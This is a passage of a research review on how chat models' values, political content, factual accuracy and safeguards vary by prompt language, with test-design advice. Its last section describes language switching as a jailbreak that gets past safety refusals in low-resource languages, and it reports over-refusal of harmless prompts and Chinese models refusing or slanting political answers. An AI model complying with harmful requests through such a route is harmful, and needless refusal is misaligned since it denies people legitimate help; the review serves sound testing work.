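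Aldahlawi and colleagues also counted the opinions that a model agreed with in exactly one language. These made up 10% of opinions for Claude, 31% for Gemini and 33% for GPT-4o mini. They link these cases to cultural norms in the training data, but each model answered each prompt only once. If GPT-4o mini's agreement in one language had been unrelated to its agreement in the others, the rates in the table imply that about 39% of opinions would have been such cases by chance. The count therefore can't be used to tell an opinion tied to one language from inconsistency.

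Two people checked 50 English and 50 Arabic classifications and agreed with all of them, so the grading was probably sound in those languages. No native speakers checked the classifications in the other four languages. All three models were small or fast ones from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Formal address and honorifics

There is little direct evidence on whether models use the right level of formality, although many languages require speakers to choose one. French speakers choose between "tu" and "vous", and Hindi speakers between "tum" and "aap". In Korean and Japanese, verb endings carry much of the same information.

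Most grammatical markers of formality are lost when researchers translate replies into English before grading them. The formality score in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* can therefore reflect vocabulary and phrasing, but not whether a Korean reply used the appropriate verb endings. A German reply that wrongly switches from "Sie" to "du" halfway through would look consistent in translation.

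The prompts themselves can also differ in formality. In the example that Aldahlawi and colleagues print, the French prompt addresses the model with the formal "votre", while the Chinese one uses the informal "你" rather than the polite "您". If a model matches the user's formality, its French and Chinese replies may differ for that reason alone.

A tester could write every prompt in a formal and an informal version and record which form the model uses in its reply. A simple program can count pronouns in French or German, while Korean and Japanese need a fluent reader or software that analyses verb endings. A fluent reader should also judge whether the form suits the situation, since a teenager and a bank customer may expect different ones.

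### Questionnaires made for people

Cultural psychologists distinguish an independent outlook, in which people see themselves mainly as separate individuals, from an interdependent one, in which they see themselves mainly as members of groups. They also distinguish analytic thinking, which focuses on an object and its properties, from holistic thinking, which gives more weight to context. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) found that OpenAI's GPT gave more interdependent and more holistic answers when tested in Chinese than in English. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

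Lu and colleagues also found a difference outside the questionnaires. GPT was more likely to recommend advertisements with an interdependent message when they asked in Chinese, which makes it harder to dismiss the questionnaire scores as a quirk of the tests. In an exploratory analysis, telling GPT to answer as a Chinese person moved its answers towards the pattern seen in Chinese, so cultural prompting could partly reproduce the effect of changing the language.

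Findings on cultural prompting are mixed. Aldahlawi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues in which describing a cultural context brought models' answers closer to local values in about 75% of cases. But *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* cites Bulté and Terryn (2025), who found only limited gains on structured surveys of values. Cultural prompting may bring answers closer to local values without reproducing what a model writes in the local language. The persona in the advice study had a similar effect.

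*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) found that Claude had one cultural profile, which surface-level interventions did not meaningfully shift. The study examined whether Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for Claude, carries the perspective of the people who wrote it. Pourdavood chose 55 questions from the World Values Survey that people in different countries answer very differently, and asked them both as direct survey questions and as realistic requests for advice. A fixed profile fits the idea that the constitution carries its writers' perspective, but English-heavy training data could also produce one.

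Personality questionnaires have given less consistent results. In a 2026 study in Royal Society Open Science, changing the language moved GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's scores in opposite directions on openness, the trait that covers curiosity and imagination. Because the two models shifted in opposite directions, the shift must depend on the model as well as the language, or on how each model handles that particular questionnaire.

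This raises the question of whether the tests measure anything stable. In people, psychologists expect a trait to show up again when they repeat or reword a test, and to predict behaviour outside it. A model's score can change for a much simpler reason, such as a tendency to agree with any statement in a given language. Suppose a questionnaire includes the statements "I have a vivid imagination" and "I do not have a good imagination", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If a and b are the two ratings, then

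openness = (a + (6 − b)) ÷ 2

Suppose a change of language makes the model agree one point more with every statement. If half the statements describe an open person and half describe the opposite, the increases cancel out and the openness score stays the same. But if all the statements describe an open person, the score rises by a full point and the model appears to have a new personality. Because agreement varied so much between languages in the sycophancy test, testers should use equal numbers of both kinds of statement and report a separate score for each.

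Testers should also look for the trait in ordinary replies, because a questionnaire score alone mainly describes how a model answers questionnaires. For example, a model that scores higher on openness in Chinese should also suggest more adventurous holidays in Chinese. Lu and colleagues' study used advertisements for this kind of check, and Pourdavood's used advice requests.

### Why some studies find almost no difference

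In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper expected large differences between languages but found few. Piper based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, copying some directly and rewriting others as requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times in each language.

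On most questions, the answers were very similar. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her, all three models told her in every language that it was not her fault. In every language, GPT-4o advised a parent who disapproved of having a gay son to be supportive. The answers differed more on open-ended questions. Asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o put good manners first in Chinese, and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese, so the difference may not be cultural. Piper concluded that people should be slow to attribute such differences to culture, since they are often random variation.

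Piper's disagreement with Anthropic comes partly from the small size of Piper's test. With 15 questions asked three times, Piper had 45 replies for each model and language. If those replies were independent, the standard error of a difference between two languages would be √(2 ÷ 45) = 0.21 standard deviations, about 19 times as large as in Anthropic's sample. A gap of 0.27 standard deviations, like the one between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, could easily go unnoticed. A tester would need about 215 independent replies in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

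The two studies also measured different things. Piper mostly compared what the models recommended, while Anthropic counted how often their replies displayed values such as encouragement or accuracy. A model can advise every parent to accept a gay son and still be more encouraging about it in Hindi than in Russian. Similarly, Pourdavood's single profile describes Claude's positions on questions that divide countries, so Claude's manner could still vary slightly between languages.

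Differences between languages are more likely to appear when test questions have no obvious right answer. Anthropic selected only subjective tasks, and the advice study used everyday conflicts in which confrontation and compromise could both be sensible. Developers have probably trained their models to respond carefully to domestic violence, so consistent answers across languages on that topic are weak evidence of consistency on more open questions.

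Piper offers another explanation. In a chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in English before answering in the user's language. A model that reasons in English might well recommend the same thing to everyone, while older models that reasoned in other languages might not. This remains a guess, because Piper asked most of the questions through an API and OpenAI does not publish its models' reasoning.

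The effect of the reasoning language would not be hard to test on an open model that displays its reasoning. Researchers could give the model several hundred advice questions in Hindi and Russian, and have it reason in English for half of the runs and in the user's language for the rest. They would then score the recommendations and the tone separately. If reasoning in English made the recommendations more alike across the two languages but the Hindi replies were still warmer than the Russian ones, the extra warmth would probably come from writing the final answer in Hindi.

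## Measuring political and factual content

A chat model can sound warmer in one language than in another, and sometimes the information it gives differs too. If a user asks in Portuguese who invented the aeroplane, a model may credit the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, whom it might not mention in English. *Same question, different history* (2026) uses this example and warns that a student or journalist cannot tell from such an answer that it depends on the language.

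For a question with a right answer, such as the deadline for registering to vote, a tester can check each reply against the law. People disagree about whether a particular government is democratic, so for that question the tester has to compare the replies in different languages and judge which is more favourable to the government. This can reveal a slant, but finding its source takes further experiments.

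### Tracing a slant to its source

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) is probably the most thorough attempt so far to measure the political content of models' answers. It links those answers to government control of the media through six studies, five of them about China. Governments that control the news put large amounts of uniformly worded text online for free, and developers collect it with the rest of their training data. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the prompt, so any effect should be strongest when the prompt is in the country's own language.

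The researchers began by checking whether state media appears in training data at all. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. For each document they listed every sequence of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure they used is

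similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

and they counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 sequences each would need to share at least 20. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying from each other or from a common source.

Of the Chinese documents, 1.64%, or 3.1 million, matched state-coordinated text, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3.3% and 24.0% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but close to the overall rate for football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text. The study cannot show what commercial developers train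 on, because they filter their data and rarely publish it.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had seen such text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and compared the continuations with the originals. They counted a phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to be changed to make the two match. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so they had probably trained on this material. But the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise, so the rates do not measure how much state media the training data contained. A model can also complete a slogan without favouring the government in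 its answers.

The third study is the only one that changed the training data and measured the result. It continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and another on ordinary web text. All versions then received the same English post-training. For 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

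After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 documents, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The slant was strongest in Chinese and spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese.

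One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on state media mixed with neutral and critical text, so a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda was bound to repeat its views. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of CulturaX's content on sensitive subjects, and that they had added the news before training the model to be an assistant. They agreed that the experiment could not reproduce commercial training. The model was also trained on the Chinese documents late in the process, when text tends to have more influence. The study therefore shows that state media can cause a slant, but not how large the slant would be in a commercial model.

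### From the laboratory to users' questions

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction with a simpler measure than the neutral-point study's. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it.

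On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Without the second group, the first result could have meant that Chinese answers were more positive about everything. The difference of 22.5 percentage points is specific to China.

The researchers then extended the test to 828 prompts about six countries, using GPT-4o to judge the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus to judge the Anthropic ones. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each family, the larger model had the wider gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Correcting the results with a sample of human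 ratings hardly changed them.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese text. People in China may write more warmly about their country without government direction, and the training experiment suggests that this matters, since ordinary web text also made the model more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect than even other state-controlled news on similar topics, so government direction seems to add to a broader difference between Chinese and English text.

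Researchers' questions may not resemble the ones people actually ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with 822 real ChatGPT prompts and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese versions again produced more favourable answers. In a separate sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or an opinion. Some of the slanted text may therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot. The study did not measure how often that happens or whether it changes anyone's mind.

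The final study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. This criterion excluded languages such as Spanish, whose online text comes from many countries with different media. The researchers asked four models about each country in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not follow this pattern, so the models were not simply more favourable in those languages whatever the subject. Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries,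 which may also differ in wealth or in how much independent writing they have online.

Waight and colleagues argue that state media is the explanation that best fits all six studies, though they do not regard any single study as decisive. Their argument seems reasonable, because an alternative would have to explain both the memorised phrases and the pattern across countries. The studies do not include a large commercial model trained twice, once with state media and once without, which would be extremely expensive.

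### Newer models and the limits of a language gap

The commercial models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, repeats the Chinese-English comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six model judges scored the answers, so the result depends less on any one judge. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, also finds more favourable answers in the local language in countries where the press is less free.

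The new tests on the website leave out any prompt that a model refused in either language. In the paper, refusals went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost to substantive ones. A model that refused more often in Chinese could therefore look less favourable to China in Chinese than it really was. Leaving out refusals makes the comparison cleaner but can exclude many prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in the Chinese–English test and 33.6% in the test across countries. A tester should report refusals separately and calculate the gap both with and without them.

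A small gap between a model's answers in two languages doesn't necessarily mean the model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons about China, because its English answers already described the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". A tester who looked only at the gap might conclude that DeepSeek was the most neutral of the models.

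*Cross-Model Audit* solves this by also comparing different models in the same language. It treats each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament and gives it a strength, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model. If two players have strengths a and b, then

probability that the first is more favourable = a ÷ (a + b)

DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the strength of the average player, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 40 ÷ 41 = 98% of comparisons with such a player. Because all the players share one scale, the same calculation shows how much a model changes between languages and how far it leans in both.

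### Prompt language or assigned nationality

A user's language can act as a hint about nationality, so a tester may wonder whether telling a model where the user comes from would have the same effect. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, tested 15 models with the 62 statements of the Political Compass. They either translated the test into 33 languages or kept it in English and assigned the model a nationality with a phrase such as "As a French citizen". For each set of results, they found the model's average position on the economic and social axes, which run from −10 to 10, and calculated how far a typical result lay from it:

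distance = √((difference on economic axis)² + (difference on social axis)²)

Changing the prompt language produced an average distance of 3.15, about two and a half times the 1.24 produced by changing only the nationality. Smaller models tended to shift less than larger ones from the same family.

Part of the gap may come from translation, because the language tests used translated statements while the nationality tests all used the same English ones. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which Helwe and colleagues think may be due to a faulty translation. Some models could complete the test in only 14 or 15 of the 33 languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the influence of wording by using 11 paraphrases of each statement in each of 14 languages.

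Ceolin works at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. CWI's *Multilingualism is a blind spot in AI systems* reports that the models gave more economically progressive answers in Dutch and more centre-conservative ones in English. In Helwe and colleagues' results, however, the English tests with assigned nationalities averaged −3.14 on the economic axis, further left than the −1.24 average across languages, so the CWI finding does not show that English generally moves models to the right.

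A model's answers to a political questionnaire may also poorly predict how it would judge a real proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages, the left-wing lean largely disappeared. The votes were inconsistent between languages, and two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A test of how a model describes tax proposals in Italian should therefore use actual tax proposals.

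### Models made in China

Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict political answers whatever their training data contain. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services offered to the public need a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the models made in China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The models made elsewhere refused at most 2.8% of the time.

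Refusals were less common in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If censored Chinese text were the only cause, switching to English should have closed more of the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness of the Chinese models is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least among the Chinese models. Pan and Xu caution that this evidence is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

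Some models apply their restrictions mainly in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English questions on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party accurately and in detail, including the 1989 killings at Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model clearly had the information, so its training must have taught it to respond differently in Chinese.

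Counting refusals can miss a slant in the answers a model gives. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. The Chinese state's framing appeared in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones, while refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese. This difference in framing was about the same size whether or not the model came from China. That fits the training-data explanation, which should apply to any model trained on text from the Chinese web. The large difference by origin that Pan and Xu found was in refusals, which developers can more easily control in post-training.

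A Chinese model can be more slanted in English than in Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in the two languages. DeepSeek scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 out of 10 in English. Qwen and Kimi also scored lower in English, but only by one point, which is too little to interpret. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and Taiwan's status is disputed, so these scores measure agreement with one position more than accuracy.

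In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rated how positive each description was. The ratings differed by language and between models from Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia and the West. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so a model's country of origin is only a rough guide to the views it expresses.

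Testers also need to vary the language separately from the country they ask about. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Ten commercial models refused an average of 34% of requests to criticise politicians in five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. A tester who asked about Thailand's king in Thai and Britain's in English could easily mistake this difference for an effect of language.

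### Accuracy in election answers

To measure accuracy, testers need a reference answer, which they should write before seeing any replies. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organisation that researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they asked six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. They had already compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and recent changes in the law. Seven analysts graded the replies with help from a language model.

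In English, 71% of replies were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or false replies made up 12% of the English replies and 18% of the Spanish ones. Most of the gap came from incomplete replies, which gave the correct basic answer but omitted something the voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the difference. When the question was whether people could vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of Spanish replies were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

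All six chatbots did worse in Spanish, but not equally. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64% to 40% and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Each model gave 150 replies in each language. If these were independent, the standard error of GPT-5.5's gap would be

√(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 150 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points, so a gap of seven could be chance. DeepSeek's gap of 24 points is over four times its standard error.

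ISD asked each question only once and chose states with recent legal changes or controversies, where errors were more likely. It also tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps. The exact rates may therefore not apply to an ordinary voter in another state, but in Proof News' earlier *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, most models tested before the 2024 election also did worse in Spanish.

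When ISD asked leading questions based on rumours about fraud or voting machines, the chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. A tester who had used only these questions would have found almost no language gap. Journalists have debunked many of these rumours in detail, whereas an accurate answer about voting by mail depends on rules that vary between states.

The gap between languages can be wider for false claims when one language has less reliable reporting. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, on ten false claims favourable to China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of Mandarin replies and 24% of English ones. When asked in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed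 a petition to impeach their president. When asked in Mandarin, it said the story was true and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Because the test used only ten claims, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the nine-point gap. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English than in Mandarin.

### Health answers with a local right answer

Correct health advice can differ between countries. Countries vaccinate children at different ages, for example, so a model that gives a Norwegian speaker and an English speaker different ages may be right both times. Waight and colleagues included a small study of 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries. It suggested that health authorities, like state media, can influence a model's answers, and that their influence depends partly on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country.

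An accuracy test should state the country in every prompt. A tester could ask in Norwegian and in English when a child in Norway should receive each vaccine, and check both replies against the Norwegian schedule. If the replies give different ages, at least one is wrong. Asking again without naming the country would show which country's schedule the model assumes. If it gives the British schedule to English speakers who live in Norway, it has assumed the wrong country, though its information about each schedule may be correct.

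Health tests also need questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as whether a set of symptoms is an emergency. For example, local medical practice cannot explain the drop in performance on romanised health messages. For both vaccines and emergencies, testers should count dangerous errors separately, because an average score gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missing detail.

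### Slant, missing knowledge or poor search results

A wrong or one-sided answer can have several causes. One of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Its developers may have trained it to avoid the subject, or it may have had too little training data about Liu because censors had removed most Chinese text about him. A correct answer in English would show that the model had the information, but it would not prove that developers had trained it to avoid the subject in Chinese. A model can retrieve a fact in one language and fail to retrieve it in another. Refusals that appear only on sensitive questions, like GLM-Z1's, are stronger evidence of a trained restriction.

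ISD's results show that a model can leave out information that it gives when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their mail ballots, but officials can still verify a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the alternative. Most of the models evidently had the information, so a tester who finds an omission should then ask a direct question in the same language.

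Search can fail because the available sources are poor or because the model doesn't search at all. NewsGuard attributes the gap it found to the sources available in each language. Chatbots cited the Chinese pages of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in Mandarin but never cited Sputnik in English. In ISD's test of practical questions, the mix of sources was similar in English and Spanish, but only a third of the replies that cited nothing were complete, and in Spanish, fewer than a tenth were. For these replies, the models had probably skipped the search and relied on what they had learned in training, which seems to have been worse in Spanish.

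To separate these causes, a tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the language gap changes with it.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Turn search off and ask for the missing fact directly | The model still cannot give the fact in the weaker language |
| Poor search results | Turn search off and supply the same reliable documents in both languages | The gap mostly disappears |
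| Political slant or restriction | Ask equally difficult questions about less sensitive subjects | The gap appears mainly on sensitive subjects |

For the Spanish election questions, the tester could give a model the state's official voting page in both languages. If the Spanish replies still left out the deadline, better search would not help, and the developer would need to improve how the model writes answers in Spanish. If they now included it, the tester would next turn search back on and check whether the model fails to search in Spanish or finds a worse page.

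## Testing whether safeguards hold in every language

A chat model's safeguards are the refusals it learns in post-training and any separate filters its developer adds. In 2023, researchers reported that models sometimes answered harmful requests in low-resource languages after refusing the same requests in English. Switching language had become a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of the problem and cites a jailbreak success rate on GPT-4 of 79% for low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the gap now varies greatly between models.

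Weak safeguards also affect people who aren't trying to get around them. The review cites a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, presented toxic local products as safe for people when it answered in Hausa. Safeguards can also be too strict in a language, so that the model refuses its speakers' harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

### Why a refusal learned in English may not carry over

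Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap partly to post-training data, because few of the examples that teach a model to refuse are in languages such as Hausa or Javanese. Adapting a model to a new language can also weaken the refusals it already has. One study in the review found this even when the further training used only harmless text.

Safeguards can also fail because a model understands a language poorly. A model that only half understands a request in Twi, a language of Ghana, may not recognise the harm in it. But it may also be unable to give a useful answer, so poor comprehension makes a model less predictable, though not necessarily more dangerous.

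A model could also understand a request and still fail to connect it with refusing. Since languages share many concepts in the middle layers, a harmful request in Hausa might be expected to resemble its English counterpart there and set off the same refusal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this resemblance in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, r(English), is what they call the English refusal direction. The same subtraction with Hausa prompts gives r(Hausa), and the share of the English signal that Hausa retains is

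retained share = (r(English) · r(Hausa)) ÷ (r(English) · r(English)) × 100%

At 100%, harmful and safe Hausa prompts would differ along the English direction as much as harmful and safe English prompts do. At 0%, they would not differ along it, and a negative figure means they differ in the opposite direction. For Swahili in Llama, the two products at layer 16 were 4.73 and 17.32, and dividing the first by the second gives 27.3%.

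| English signal retained at layer 16 (%) | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 27.3 | −7.4 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 5.8 | 3.7 | 8.6 |

Oppong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They did not alter the hidden states to see whether refusals returned, so the missing signal may accompany the failures without causing them. They also note that tokenizers break Amharic into so many pieces that the hidden states may be distorted for reasons unrelated to refusal.

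Their figures on behaviour only partly match the ones on hidden states. On average, they found a probability of about 1% that a model would answer a harmful prompt with one of several standard refusal phrases. The probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model. In Swahili it was 0.2%. These are averages over all the models, so the probability for Swahili could be higher in Llama, but they are not what one would expect if the English direction largely determined whether a model refuses. The measure also misses refusals that use different wording.

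Native speakers on the team also read the replies. Mistral complied with one harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request. Many other replies repeated the prompt, switched language or, in Amharic, turned into garbled script.

An earlier study that Oppong and colleagues cite found that the refusal direction was universal across languages, but it examined languages in which the models already had working safeguards. Both findings could be right, because models of this size receive no explicit safety training in African languages. Researchers could test the cause by steering a model along the English refusal direction as it processes harmful Hausa prompts. If the model then refused, and steering along random directions had no such effect, the missing refusal signal would be a likely cause of the failure to refuse.

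### What to count

A model can respond to a harmful request safely, unsafely or with something that makes no sense, and counting nonsensical replies as failures can greatly raise the measured failure rate. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of 63.81% for Qwen3-8B on harmful prompts in Swahili, even after the researchers had trained it to be safer. That rate includes invalid replies, which made up 57.14% of all replies, while only 6.67% were unsafe.

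A tester who counted the invalid replies as safe would therefore have reported a failure rate of 6.67% for the same model. Among replies that made sense, the unsafe share was

6.67 ÷ (100 − 57.14) = 15.6%

The last figure matters most for future versions of the model. If the next one writes better Swahili but is no more likely to refuse, unsafe answers could more than double. Testers should report unsafe and invalid replies separately, so that confused answers are not counted as safe.

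Testers should sort replies to harmless prompts, like replies to harmful ones, into helpful answers, refusals and invalid replies. If the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones, they also serve as a comprehension check. If a model gives a sensible answer to a harmless Swahili question, its response to a harmful one on the same subject is probably not due to confusion.

Refusals also need careful counting. A study of 12 Indian languages, cited in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that requiring a particular reply format increased refusals without preventing unsafe answers. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. However, the scoring program searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written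 in Yoruba as compliance. It was also likely to count any reply of fewer than 20 words as a refusal.

The English prompts in that test were blunt, while the others placed the request in a culturally familiar setting, so the setting could account for some of the gap. The test also used only 14 prompts per language. A refusal rate of 35% is about 5 out of 14, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 65%, so Faruna's ranking of the four African languages is very weak evidence of how they actually compare. The study may well have found a real weakness, but its data are too limited to establish how large it is.

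### Harm in local terms

Translated prompts may ask about an American extremist group in Amharic but never mention an Ethiopian one. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a dataset, MSafeTemp, to cover both general and local harms. They took English requests from existing safety tests, had a language model replace the harmful terms with labelled blanks, and translated the resulting templates. The blanks could then hold general harmful terms, names of local groups or events, or harmless words, so testers can compare closely matched prompts that differ mainly in those terms.

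Local prompts were not generally harder to refuse. They lowered the rate of unsafe answers for five of seven models on one set of requests and six of seven on another, though they raised it for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. What they did was reveal different failures. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, general and local terms led to unsafe answers about equally often, but the overlap between the requests that failed was only 0.40–0.45, where

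overlap = requests that failed with both ÷ requests that failed with either

Suppose 100 requests fail in each version and the overlap is 0.42. About 59 requests then fail in both, so a tester who used only the translated version would miss the other 41 that fail with local terms.

Only someone who knows the language and the place can tell whether a prompt is natural and harmful there. In Oppong and colleagues' study, native speakers corrected every machine translation, wrote a local version and reviewed one another's work. Neuwinger and colleagues could not do this in 60 languages, so they relied on model judges and had safety experts check a sample in 11 languages. The experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

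This makes the over-refusal figures hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the supposedly harmless prompts in one of the test sets. If about 35% of those prompts were questionable, every prompt it refused could have been one that a cautious person might hesitate over. Gemma 4 31B refused only 3.2% of the same prompts, so GPT-OSS-20B is clearly more reluctant, but the test can't show which model has the better threshold for refusing.

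### How many prompts each language needs

A model that gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts may still have a true failure rate of about 3%. If p is the true rate, the chance that n independent prompts all receive safe answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or about one in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, a tester cannot rule out a rate that would produce a clean result that often. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule for tests with no failures:

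highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

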